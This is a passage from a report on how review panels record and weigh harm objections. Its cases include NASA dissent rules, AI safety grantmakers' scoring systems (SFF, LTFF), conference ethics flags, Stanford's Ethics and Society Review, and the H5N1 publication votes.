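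Yet this puts the strongest objection at the stage where mistakes are easiest to undo. Developers can remove a bad change from the shared code in minutes, but they can't retrieve a release from everyone who has downloaded it. Publishing a corrected version is usually good enough for ordinary software, but it would not be for project B, because attackers could keep using the first version. A panel that reviews a dangerous project in stages should allow a strong objection at the last stage too, particularly if the danger appears only when the parts are combined.

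### Dissent at NASA

NASA's rules for objections reflect two fatal accidents. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold. The official inquiry found that the people who made the final decision did not know of this advice. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

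NASA's current requirements for managing space projects (NPR 7120.5) give a team member three choices about a decision. They can agree, disagree but support it fully, or disagree and file a formal dissent. A formal dissent is for issues the objector thinks are important enough for higher management to review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The next level of management decides, and its decision goes into the project's record. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal further, if necessary to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

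This is an advisory objection with a right of appeal. The dissenter can't stop the project, but can make a more senior person take responsibility for continuing. Writing down the agreed facts together also helps that person see whether the dispute is about evidence or about how much risk to accept.

### The "no-go" before STS-121

The clearest public case is NASA's June 2006 review of whether the shuttle Discovery was ready for STS-121, the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. On the first, in 2005, a large piece of foam had again come off the fuel tank, though it missed the shuttle. NASA had removed the part of the foam responsible, but had not redesigned the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that cover brackets on the tank.

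Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, recorded "no-go". They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying because foam from them could hit and fatally damage the shuttle. Other managers supported the launch, and Administrator Michael Griffin sided with them. Griffin argued that delay had its own risks because NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010, so lost months would put later crews under pressure to fly faster to finish the International Space Station.

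O'Connor and Scolese did not take their objection further. They explained publicly that they feared for the vehicle but did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return. The astronauts could inspect the shuttle in orbit and attempt repairs, and if those failed, they could shelter on the space station until a rescue mission arrived. The two officials therefore recorded separate judgments about losing the spacecraft and losing its crew, which a simple "no" would have merged.

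Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later, but the landing is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose the objectors had put the chance of losing the shuttle at 2% and the supporters at 0.5%. The objectors would then have given a safe flight a 98% chance and the supporters 99.5%, so the landing would favour the supporters' estimate only slightly.

The objection changed how NASA made the decision, though it did not delay the launch. The person with final authority heard the case against flying, which had not happened before Challenger's last flight. Griffin had to defend the choice in public, and everyone could see which loss NASA was prepared to risk. The justification also came to depend on the plan for sheltering the crew, so a problem with that plan would have been a reason to reconsider.

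### Who can object, and at what cost

| | IESG | Apache code changes | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Area Directors | Members with a binding vote | Any team member |
| Reasons required | Written, and of a kind the published criteria allow | A technical justification | A written account of both positions |
| Who can override | The other directors | Nobody, if the reason is valid | Higher management, up to the Administrator |
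| Main risk to the objector | Extra work and public criticism | Arguments with fellow volunteers | Damage to a career, despite rules against retaliation |

In each system, objecting takes the reviewer's time, and Kumari gives this as one reason directors don't enter a Discuss lightly. In extreme cases, the IETF can also recall a director who abuses the position.

The personal risk is probably greatest at NASA, where the people who hear a dissent may also decide on the dissenter's next job. O'Connor and Scolese both stayed in senior positions after dissenting over STS-121, and Scolese served as acting Administrator in 2009. This is weak evidence that the protection works, because they held two of the agency's most senior technical posts and had a duty to give an independent opinion. A junior engineer has less protection. During Columbia's last flight, one engineer wrote an email pressing for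 pictures of the wing but never sent it.

Requiring reasons works best when the objector can point to a specific fault and the author can fix it. Most Discusses and Apache vetoes are of this kind. A warning that a whole project is too dangerous is harder to state as a list of corrections. If the reasons are too dangerous to circulate, a panel could accept a confidential explanation and show it to a second qualified reviewer. That reviewer would confirm that the concern is serious, much as an Apache member confirms a veto.

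How far colleagues should be able to override an objection depends on what they can repair afterwards. The IETF can replace a faulty standard, although the old one may stay in use. Huitema found that software makers were removing the two obsolete encryption methods very slowly. Discovery's crew had somewhere to shelter if the foam damaged their shuttle, but NASA could not have replaced a lost shuttle before the programme ended. When a panel overrides a harm report, it should therefore write down what it would do if the objector was right.

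## AI safety grantmakers that score harm

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both ask several reviewers to put numbers on each grant application, but they combine them differently. At SFF, each reviewer directs a share of the money, so a project can get funding if only one reviewer strongly supports it. LTFF, which is now closing, averaged scores that could be negative, so one reviewer's negative score could be enough to prevent a grant.

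### How the S-process spends money

SFF calls its method the S-process, for "simulation process". The funder, Jaan Tallinn, picks a group of reviewers known as recommenders. He picked six in 2021 and twelve in 2024.

For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, depending on how much money the applicant already has. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the total beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. By 2024, they could build the curve from several straight lines instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a recommender four times, explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that this made it easier to give a group its first $100,000 as a high priority and little or nothing after that.

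The software then allocates the money in turns until the budgets run out. On each turn, it assigns $1,000 from one recommender's budget to the application where that $1,000 has the highest marginal value on the recommender's curves, given what everyone has contributed so far. Tallinn sets the budgets by drawing similar curves for the recommenders, and can adjust the final grants. In 2021 the largest budget was about twice the smallest.

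Suppose reviewer 1 has $150,000 to give and likes two projects, D and B. Project D is popular with the whole panel, while reviewer 5 thinks project B would help attackers. Reviewer 1 values the first dollar to D at 10 and each further dollar steadily less, reaching zero at $200,000. For B, the value starts at 5 and falls steadily to zero at $100,000. The first $100,000 goes to D, at which point another dollar to either project is worth 5. The two projects share the remaining $50,000 equally, so D ends up with $125,000 and B with $25,000.

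Reviewer 5 can refuse to fund B by entering a zero. Entering −10 instead would make no difference, because reviewer 1's budget is allocated according to reviewer 1's own curves. The system is a champion rule with a budget for each recommender, and as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) points out, it favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

Reviewer 5 can even help B by accident. If reviewer 5 gives $50,000 to D, reviewer 1 sees less need to fund D and moves money to B, which now gets $50,000 instead of $25,000. An objector therefore has a reason to withhold money from projects that both reviewers like and let the other reviewer fund them. Mowshowitz was tempted by this sort of move in 2021, when colleagues were considering projects he thought harmful, but he believed everyone had tried to play honestly.

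### What an objector could do in 2021

The 2021 round gave away $9.6 million. Recommenders could fund projects that their colleagues considered harmful, and whether those colleagues thought a project was mediocre or terrible made almost no difference to the allocation.

Persuasion had some effect. Several organisations had a potential backer on the panel but looked harmful to somebody else, and many of them received nothing. Mowshowitz also thought somebody would have issued an ultimatum if one particular organisation, and possibly one or two others, had been about to receive money, but nobody found out whether an ultimatum would have worked.

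Persuasion works best for harms that are easy to explain. Mowshowitz worried about less tangible ones, such as the habits that a grant encourages in other applicants, and often failed to get these worries across. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the panel might have missed something, or that the worries might have been mistaken.

Each recommender's only formal power at the start of the round was to keep a grant off SFF's public list by objecting to it, though the grant would still go ahead. They unanimously agreed to give up this power, because not objecting to a grant would look like endorsing it. It was also an odd power, since it would have hidden the grants that outsiders had most reason to examine.

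Afterwards, Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone in the round could see. These would be advisory objections, in this report's terms, and would not automatically cancel anyone's support. Other recommenders would decide how to respond, distinguishing between being persuaded by an argument and making allowance for an opinion they didn't share.

Mowshowitz had also looked for a formula to combine objections with support, but found that every candidate formula gave recommenders terrible incentives. Part of the difficulty is that the values on each curve are relative to one recommender's other options, so a 10 from one recommender need not mean the same as a 10 from another. Nobody in 2021 entered values that differed by factors of ten or a hundred, although Mowshowitz thought the real differences were that large. Subtracting objections from support would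 also have rewarded exaggeration.

Another part of the proposal was to fund widely supported organisations first, then divide the rest of the money among recommenders. Reviewer 5 would then have no reason to withhold support from project D. Reviewer 1 could still spend what was left on B.

### The averaged recommender

SFF has since added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated reviewer whose curves are the average of everyone's. It appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In 2025 SFF weighted the curves to give each person equal influence, which should help with the lack of a common unit.

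| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total recommended | $19.0 million | $34.3 million |
| Recommended by the averaged recommender | $1.7 million (9%) | $3.6 million (10%) |

The average helps projects like C, which most reviewers like a little and none likes a lot. In 2024 the Future Society received $97,000, Pour Demain $70,000 and History Lab $27,000, all from the averaged recommender. Averaging also gives recommenders a reason to rate applications they don't expect to fund. Mowshowitz says he did this in 2024 because every rating now affected the average.

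If negative values count, project B's five estimates average −1.2 and B gets nothing from the averaged recommender. If the lowest possible entry is zero, reviewer 5's −10 becomes 0 and B averages +0.8, the same as A.

SFF describes the curves and the average in its announcements but doesn't mention negative values, so it's unclear from public sources whether recommenders can enter them. The best evidence is Mowshowitz's (2026) statement in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has stayed the same since 2021 except for a preliminary screening of applications. This suggests SFF didn't adopt the proposal for negative numbers, but it isn't conclusive because the same summary omits the averaged recommender.

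Even if negative values count, they can directly affect only the tenth of the money that is allocated by the average. Individual recommenders decide where the rest goes, unless Tallinn cuts the budget of a recommender whose choices look dangerous or removes a grant at the end. Reviewer 5's objection therefore matters mainly if it persuades Tallinn or a colleague.

### Public disendorsement

Recommenders who oppose a grant can now disown it publicly. SFF puts an asterisk beside the grant for each person who does this. This reverses the original 2021 rule, because the grant stays on the list and readers can see that somebody objected.

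Recommenders rarely use this option. No organisation received an asterisk in the second round of 2023. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute received two asterisks and $119,000. All of the money came from the "freedom track", a group of three recommenders SFF had asked to pay special attention to freedom, and none from the averaged recommender. In 2025 Ovelle Bio received two asterisks and Zig Zag Technology received one, out of the 89 organisations counted in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

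Ovelle Bio received $667,000, including $108,000 from the averaged recommender. The values its two critics entered on their curves didn't lower the average enough to stop the grant. An asterisk doesn't show who objected or why, and a recommender might disown a grant as wasteful or embarrassing rather than dangerous. Adding a one-line reason would make the asterisk far more useful.

Some money also goes out before any recommender can object. A separate group of "speculators" can make quick grants to applicants, and an application normally needs one of these grants to enter the main round. By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, speculators had paid out $6.7 million, nearly a fifth of the round's expected total. If the recommenders later recommend a smaller sum, the applicant keeps the earlier grant. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University received a speculation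 grant of $480,000, while the main round recommended $32,000.

SFF refills speculators' budgets according to how highly the recommenders rate their choices. A speculator who backed project B might therefore have less to give next time, which is a useful incentive but comes too late to stop the project.

### The 2026 round and its critics

SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, and proposals in its main round rose from about 120 to about 200. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of that year's recommenders complained that the work took far longer than the promised 30 hours. SFF had allowed an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The recommender didn't think they had read any application in full.

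The critic also thought that some curves didn't reflect what the recommenders believed. One experienced recommender had drawn every curve so that extra money became worthless by $1.7 million, and changed some of them after the critic disagreed. Someone, possibly the same recommender, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. If people find it hard to say how much good a million dollars would do, they will probably find it even harder to put a number on harm.

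A member of the team behind the software replied in the comments that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had divided the detailed work among themselves. The commenter also said the team had found four damaged notes in its logs, would help restore them, and planned to interview recommenders about improvements. Mowshowitz called the specific criticisms valid but still viewed SFF positively overall.

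This argument was mostly about workload, but workload also affects harm reports. If twelve recommenders each form opinions on 50 of 200 applications, the average application gets three opinions. The other nine recommenders may only have skimmed it, so the fact that they reported no harm is very weak evidence that the project is safe.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists the unilateralist's curse among the possible reasons to prefer an ordinary foundation to the S-process. The essay gives this point modest weight, on the grounds that funding the best projects from each of several perspectives also has value. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's software, replied that the S-process produces criticism that a foundation would suppress. A foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to appear united to the donor, while recommenders with different worldviews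 can criticize each other's choices.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched an alternative, Lightcone Commons, in 2026. Its first round was to distribute about $20 million, with recommendations due around 23 October. Reviewers, called evaluators, rank projects in the order they would fund them and say how much each should get before the next one becomes an equally good use of money. Funders can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

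The new platform gives objectors no more formal power than SFF does. Habryka rules out vetoes and offers no way to block another funder's grant. Evaluators list projects in order of priority, with nowhere to report harm. They leave dangerous projects off the list, along with useless ones and ones they haven't read, and they no longer have to look at every application.

Objections go into written comments and recorded debates instead, which funders can study before they commit money. A funder who agrees with reviewer 5 about project B can decline to follow reviewer 1. This depends on funders reading the material, and Habryka suggests that those who don't already trust one of the evaluators spend about ten hours on it.

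Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which could discourage them from warning about dangerous projects. An evaluator who recommends $1 million of grants earns $20,000, but gets nothing directly for showing that a project is dangerous. Good criticism may increase a critic's earnings later if it persuades funders to trust the critic with more money. A funder who wanted more warnings could also pay somebody a fixed fee to look for problems.

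### Scores from −5 to +5

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million according to EA Funds, which ran it. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one fund manager investigated each application and scored it on the −5 to +5 scale. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund compared the average with its funding threshold.

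In principle, a zero meant that the grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. A project had to reach a higher bar to be worth the money, so a +1 counted against the grant even though it meant that the project was slightly useful.

LTFF raised its funding bar twice as good applications increased and donations did not keep up. The table shows how this affected three sets of scores.

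| Period | Bar | 5, 4 and 0 (average 3.00) | 5, 4 and −1 (average 2.67) | 4, 4 and −1 (average 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

At a bar of 2.9, the difference between a 0 and a −1 decides whether the second case is funded, though it would not have a year earlier. The harm is the same in every row, so the objection carried more weight only because money was short. A large donation would have lowered the bar, and the same −1 would no longer have changed the outcome. That makes sense for a judgment about value for money, but a project is equally dangerous however much money the fund has.

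The fund said it would never support projects it believed to be harmful on balance, however much money it raised. But it averaged its managers' scores, so it could still fund a project that one manager believed was harmful on balance. For example, scores of 5, 4 and −1 average about 2.7, which would have cleared a bar of 2.5.

The rule also depended on who chose to score. If all five example reviewers score project A and the four with no opinion give it 0, it averages 0.8 and fails. If those four leave the form blank, A passes on reviewer 1's +4. Project B gets +4 from reviewer 1 and −5, the lowest score available, from reviewer 5, so it averages −0.5 and fails. Project C gets 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1, so it averages 1 and also fails. A passes while B and C fail, as they did at the start under a champion rule with a veto, but here nobody has a formal veto. This result depends on reviewers leaving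 the form blank when they have no view and writing 0 only when they have looked and found nothing of value.

The scores were a poor record of how much harm managers expected. LTFF acknowledged that they were imprecise except near the funding bar, because managers mainly wanted to know whether a grant would clear it. Once an application was clearly going to fail, managers had little reason to consider whether it deserved a −1 or a −4. A later panel that looked up a refused project could easily mistake its score for a careful estimate of harm.

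### When fund managers softened a negative score

Managers knew that a negative score was powerful, and some adjusted their scoring accordingly. One explained in an online discussion that if a grant seemed slightly harmful, but the danger was neither worrying nor certain, the usual response was a positive score well below the bar, which more confident colleagues could outvote. Another entered negative scores but, when unsure, offered to change or delete them if others felt strongly.

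Suppose two managers give 5 and 4, and a third has a vague feeling that the project is a −1.

| What the third manager does | Average | Result at a bar of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Enters −1 | 2.67 | Fails |
| Enters +1 instead | 3.33 | Passes |
| Enters −1, then deletes it | 4.50 | Passes |

Softening the score is reasonable if the third manager shares the others' goals and knows less than they do, because it stops a faint doubt from acting as a veto. But the record then shows mild support for the project, and anyone who counts negative scores will underestimate how often managers saw harm. Offering to withdraw the −1 is better, because colleagues see the real judgment before they decide. The fund would also need to keep a record of the withdrawn score.

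A more serious risk is that a score just below zero can mean either a small harm or a small chance of a disaster. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing good worth 5 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. Its expected value is −0.5, the same as that of a project certain to do harm worth 0.5. A manager who habitually rounds weak negatives up to +1 would hide both kinds of harm. It would be safer to soften a score only when the worst plausible outcome is also mild.

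LTFF briefly tried weighted voting, which could have let a manager enter a −1 and give it little weight, but moved away from it.

### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund and LTFF's successors

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) uses almost the same rule. *Our grantmaking process* again gives a scale from −5 to +5, and the average score must exceed a bar that is likely between 2.5 and 3. Both of the cases above fall within that range. If the bar is 2.5, scores of 5, 4 and −1 would pass, with an average of about 2.67. If it is 3, even scores of 5, 4 and 0 would fail, because their average is exactly 3.

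The fund also tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious damage. It worries particularly about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. The average score isn't enough to identify these grants, because a project with a 90% chance of a +5 and a 10% chance of a −5 has an expected value of +4, which is well above the bar. Managers have to notice the 10% chance of harm and treat it as a separate reason to refuse. Other reviewers later check mostly for matters such as charity law, and almost every approved application passes.

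The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided in 2026 to close it, mainly because they wanted to do other work and found some of their favourite grants legally awkward to make. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they will distribute about $2.8 million, primarily through Lightcone Commons. The managers used to give negative scores to projects they judged harmful, but they will spend most of the fund's remaining money on a platform where they can only leave such projects off their list. Another $0.9 million goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched without announcing how its staff would score applications.

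### Paying to object at Gitcoin

In 2020, Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, tried letting people pay to object to a project by making a negative contribution. Gitcoin used quadratic funding, in which small donations determine how a larger matching fund is divided. In the standard formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Four donations of $25 give (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, so the matching fund adds $300 to the donors' $100.

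For a negative contribution, the formula subtracts the square root of the amount before squaring the sum. One person who spends $25 against the project reduces its total to 15² = $225. Spending $100 reduces it to 10² = $100, which eliminates the match. As in quadratic voting, quadrupling the payment only doubles the amount subtracted. But a small project is easy to defund. If project A had only one donor, who gave $25, one opponent could reduce its total to zero by spending $25. Gitcoin did not keep the feature.

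## Harm flags in the review of research and papers

A funder can refuse a project before it starts, but a conference usually sees a paper after the work is finished. By then, rejecting the paper can't undo a breach of privacy, and it may not keep a dangerous method secret if the paper is already online. The large AI conferences still ask reviewers about ethics separately from scientific quality, and reviewers have raised several thousand concerns this way since 2021.

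### How conferences handle a flag

At NeurIPS, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then advise on possible harms and suggest changes, but the main committee makes every decision. According to NeurIPS (2026), the committee rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases, when the paper grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. A flag is therefore an advisory objection. The public may never see it, because NeurIPS doesn't label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics review.

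ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* describe a stricter filter for papers on language technology. Whoever flags a paper must justify the flag, and ethics chairs decide whether the paper needs a full ethics review. The chairs may not learn which papers are accepted. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), that year's ethics chairs asked that future chairs be told.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the form used by ICML, another large AI conference. Reviewers can tick an ethics flag, choose the kind of expertise needed and explain their concern. The choices include harmful applications, privacy and security, discrimination, legal compliance, research practice and plagiarism. Several of these concern how the authors did the work, so a flag doesn't always mean that publication would be worse than the status quo. For example, a plagiarised paper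 may do the public no harm. A paper can also follow every research rule and still describe an attack that readers could carry out.

The separate box lets a reviewer think well of a paper and still raise concerns about it. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at the ICLR conference in which the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while colleagues who raised no ethical concern gave it 4 or 5. Reviewer 5 could likewise give project B a high scientific score and flag it as dangerous.

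How much detail to collect is less settled. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), people interviewed about security and privacy conferences disagreed about whether to use a yes-or-no flag or a severity rating, and three wanted no ratings because they thought these made reviewers think less about ethics. But the interviewees agreed that a written explanation was essential. The NeurIPS form had no space for one in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the chairs therefore had to go through 115 flagged papers for which nobody had named a type of concern, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them.

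### Counts and outcomes

The table combines figures from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) with later figures from NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024).

| Year | Papers flagged at NeurIPS | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 2.9% | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | Four recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
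| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None given |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | None given |

The 2021 figures leave out a separate track for datasets, which had ten flags and one paper rejected partly on ethical grounds. For 2022, Luccioni and colleagues give a slightly higher total of 500 flags. The four serious cases that year were all in the datasets track, whose chairs made the final decisions.

NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 2025, up from 377, but does not give the number of flagged papers. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged papers at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew a great deal in that time.

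Very few harm flags stop a paper. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021, and all eight eventually got in. The chairs rejected a ninth paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline. In the internet standards process, by contrast, an unfixable fault is normally not a reason to block a proposal.

In 2021, 16% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. This doesn't show that the flags lowered their chances of acceptance, because some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as poorly presented results. In both 2021 and 2023, only about a fifth of the flagged papers in the main track were flagged for harmful applications or impact, the category closest to the danger in project B.

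### Whether another panel would notice

In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not random. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

If every flag had been correct and every problem equally easy to spot, such a small overlap would imply that about 170 of the 882 papers had problems and that both committees missed three-quarters of them. The real number is probably lower because many flags were mistaken, and this estimate is very rough because it is based on only three papers.

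Ethics reviewers agreed more often. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two of them examined a flagged paper, both saw an issue 39% of the time and neither did 35% of the time. They therefore agreed on about 74% of papers, compared with 50% expected by chance. Judging a paper that somebody has already flagged is easier than finding it, so the first step, flagging papers, is probably the weakest part of the system.

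Requiring flags from two reviewers would make that step worse. Only eight papers in 2021 had flags from more than one reviewer, so NeurIPS would have examined those eight instead of 265. Asking an ethics reviewer to check each flag removes mistaken flags without discarding warnings from a single reviewer. The organisers also found some missed papers by searching for terms such as the names of withdrawn datasets. This works for familiar problems, but project B might not contain any of those terms.

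### When a flagged paper goes elsewhere

Researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference, where perhaps nobody knows about the earlier objection. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, which let Nishi and colleagues match 446 flagged papers, all rejected or withdrawn, to later versions and check whether the authors had changed the part of the research that caused concern.

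| Change related to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 217 |
| Mainly wording or discussion | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% of the papers had changes to the research itself, such as new safety tests or limits on access to data. In the 25 review histories the team read closely, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions from later versions.

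The 17% figure probably understates how well authors respond to flags. Some flags require no change, and in six of the 25 histories the authors were already following the practice in question. If a third of ICLR's flags were groundless, as at NeurIPS in 2021, authors changed the research in about a quarter of the cases that needed a change. The figure also can't include authors who gave up a project because of a flag.

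Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier harm flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without showing the old reviews to the new panel. If a second committee has only a 13% chance of noticing the same problem, disclosure would preserve many warnings that would otherwise be lost. It would also preserve groundless flags, so the authors' reply should be passed on with each flag.

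### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines AI projects before researchers receive funding. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the review's first year. Applicants write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they will address them. The funder first selects proposals on merit, then at least two ESR panellists comment on each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The ratings help the panel decide which proposals to discuss and send back. Researchers see the comments but not the ratings. The funder makes the final decision but doesn't release the grant until the review ends.

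High scientific merit therefore can't cancel out a harm rating, as it could if the two were averaged. However, because the ESR review comes second, nobody there examines a proposal that the funder has already turned down. If the applicants find money elsewhere, there is no record of whether the proposal was dangerous.

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six applicants for large grants and from 10 of the 35 applicants for small ones. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. A reader could not tell from the final recommendations alone that anyone had objected so strongly.

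One team planned to analyse satellite images and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. The researchers argued that the project added little to the danger because such governments could already collect the data they needed. They were right to compare the project with the status quo, but whether their argument holds depends on the facts. Panellists pointed out that the researchers had assumed malicious users would find other datasets more attractive. They suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area were already being watched, but did not require a reply.

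Researchers on 23 of the 35 small grants answered a survey, and all were willing to use the ESR again. Of these, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, though Stanford University gives a range of 37% to 77% because there were so few answers. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change, while six more were at an early stage and expected to make some. One team was considering rebuilding its research around privacy. Another researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel, so even a review before funding can come too late. The study had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the ESR.

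Most interviewees thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but several wanted it to work with the researchers first. One doubted that the panel should have much power over funding unless it also took some of the blame when an approved project went wrong. But a panel that can only be criticised for what it approves would have a reason to refuse too much.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals representing over $67 million in research funds, according to the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024). Possible deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects. A concern that common can't by itself be a reason to refuse a project, and the funder could not tell from a misuse flag alone which cases were serious.

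In one such case, a team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic and realised that its tool could help someone design a poison. The ESR asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the ESR for more advice. This led the ESR to develop guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. When no feasible safeguard is good enough, the ESR tells the funder that it does not think the benefits outweigh the risks. That is a full harm report, but Stanford HAI does not say how often the ESR has made one.

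### How AI companies vet their own papers

Employees of an AI company may need permission to submit a paper. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Joshua Berkowitz, summarising the report, says that researchers had to convince several people of a paper's merits and that "strategic" papers on generative AI could be embargoed for six months. DeepMind said the changes helped researchers by making things clear early on.

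The reported objections were mainly commercial. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or papers that made its Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

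OpenAI has faced similar complaints about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that four people told Wired the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, one of the two who left, wrote in a farewell message about a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

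These accounts come mostly from anonymous or departing staff, and commercial objections are more likely to reach a newspaper than uncontroversial safety ones. The accounts therefore don't show how often either company holds back a paper because it is dangerous.

### Objections on other grounds

A company might delay a paper about a weakness in a rival's model so that it can warn the rival and give it time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Bengio and colleagues list failure to give such warnings among the common ethical problems in NeurIPS papers. But the company might also delay the paper to avoid a public quarrel, or because its own model has the same weakness. If the log records only "approved" or "held", all three cases would have the same entry, and a reader could not tell whether the panel objected because of harm.

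Suppose a company blocks ten papers in one year, two because they would help attackers and eight because they would help competitors. The next year it blocks 18, and all the additional ones are blocked for commercial reasons. Objections in the log rise by 80%, which the company could present as growing caution about safety even though it still blocked only two papers for safety reasons.

A manager who vetoes a paper to protect a trade secret is a private-value reviewer, so the veto is correct under the model behind the three-option vote. But that model does not include the loss to people outside the panel who would have learned from the paper. If the paper describes faults in a product that millions of people use, refusing it could do more harm than publishing it.

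A "reason" box is necessary but not enough, because if safety objections carry more weight than commercial ones, people with commercial objections have an incentive to call them safety concerns. Asking what would resolve the objection helps too. If the danger lies in a working attack, removing the attack or waiting for a fix should usually resolve a safety objection. An objection that lasts until the company's next product launch is probably commercial. A confidential check by a qualified outsider could settle doubtful cases.

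Companies are entitled to keep some secrets, and a panel could openly record a commercial objection as commercial. It should then count refusals made for commercial reasons separately, so that nobody mistakes them for evidence of danger. The distinction between commercial objections and danger also matters when a company decides whether to release a model.

### The H5N1 votes

The US government faced a clearer safety question in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people. While Science and Nature were considering the teams' papers, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board could recommend restrictions but not impose them.

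The board's unanimous first recommendation, announced in December 2011, was that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012, the board considered revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarification. The government accepted this advice, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

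The revised Fouchier paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Between the votes, the board had also heard confidential security information and new evidence that knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature.

The alternatives had changed too. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, experts had concluded that there was no practical way to quickly set up a system for giving the missing details only to people who needed them. Partial publication had looked like a compromise in December, but by March it risked keeping the details from health officials as well. A member could therefore have voted for publication while still being just as worried about misuse. The tally doesn't separate such members from those who now thought the danger was small.

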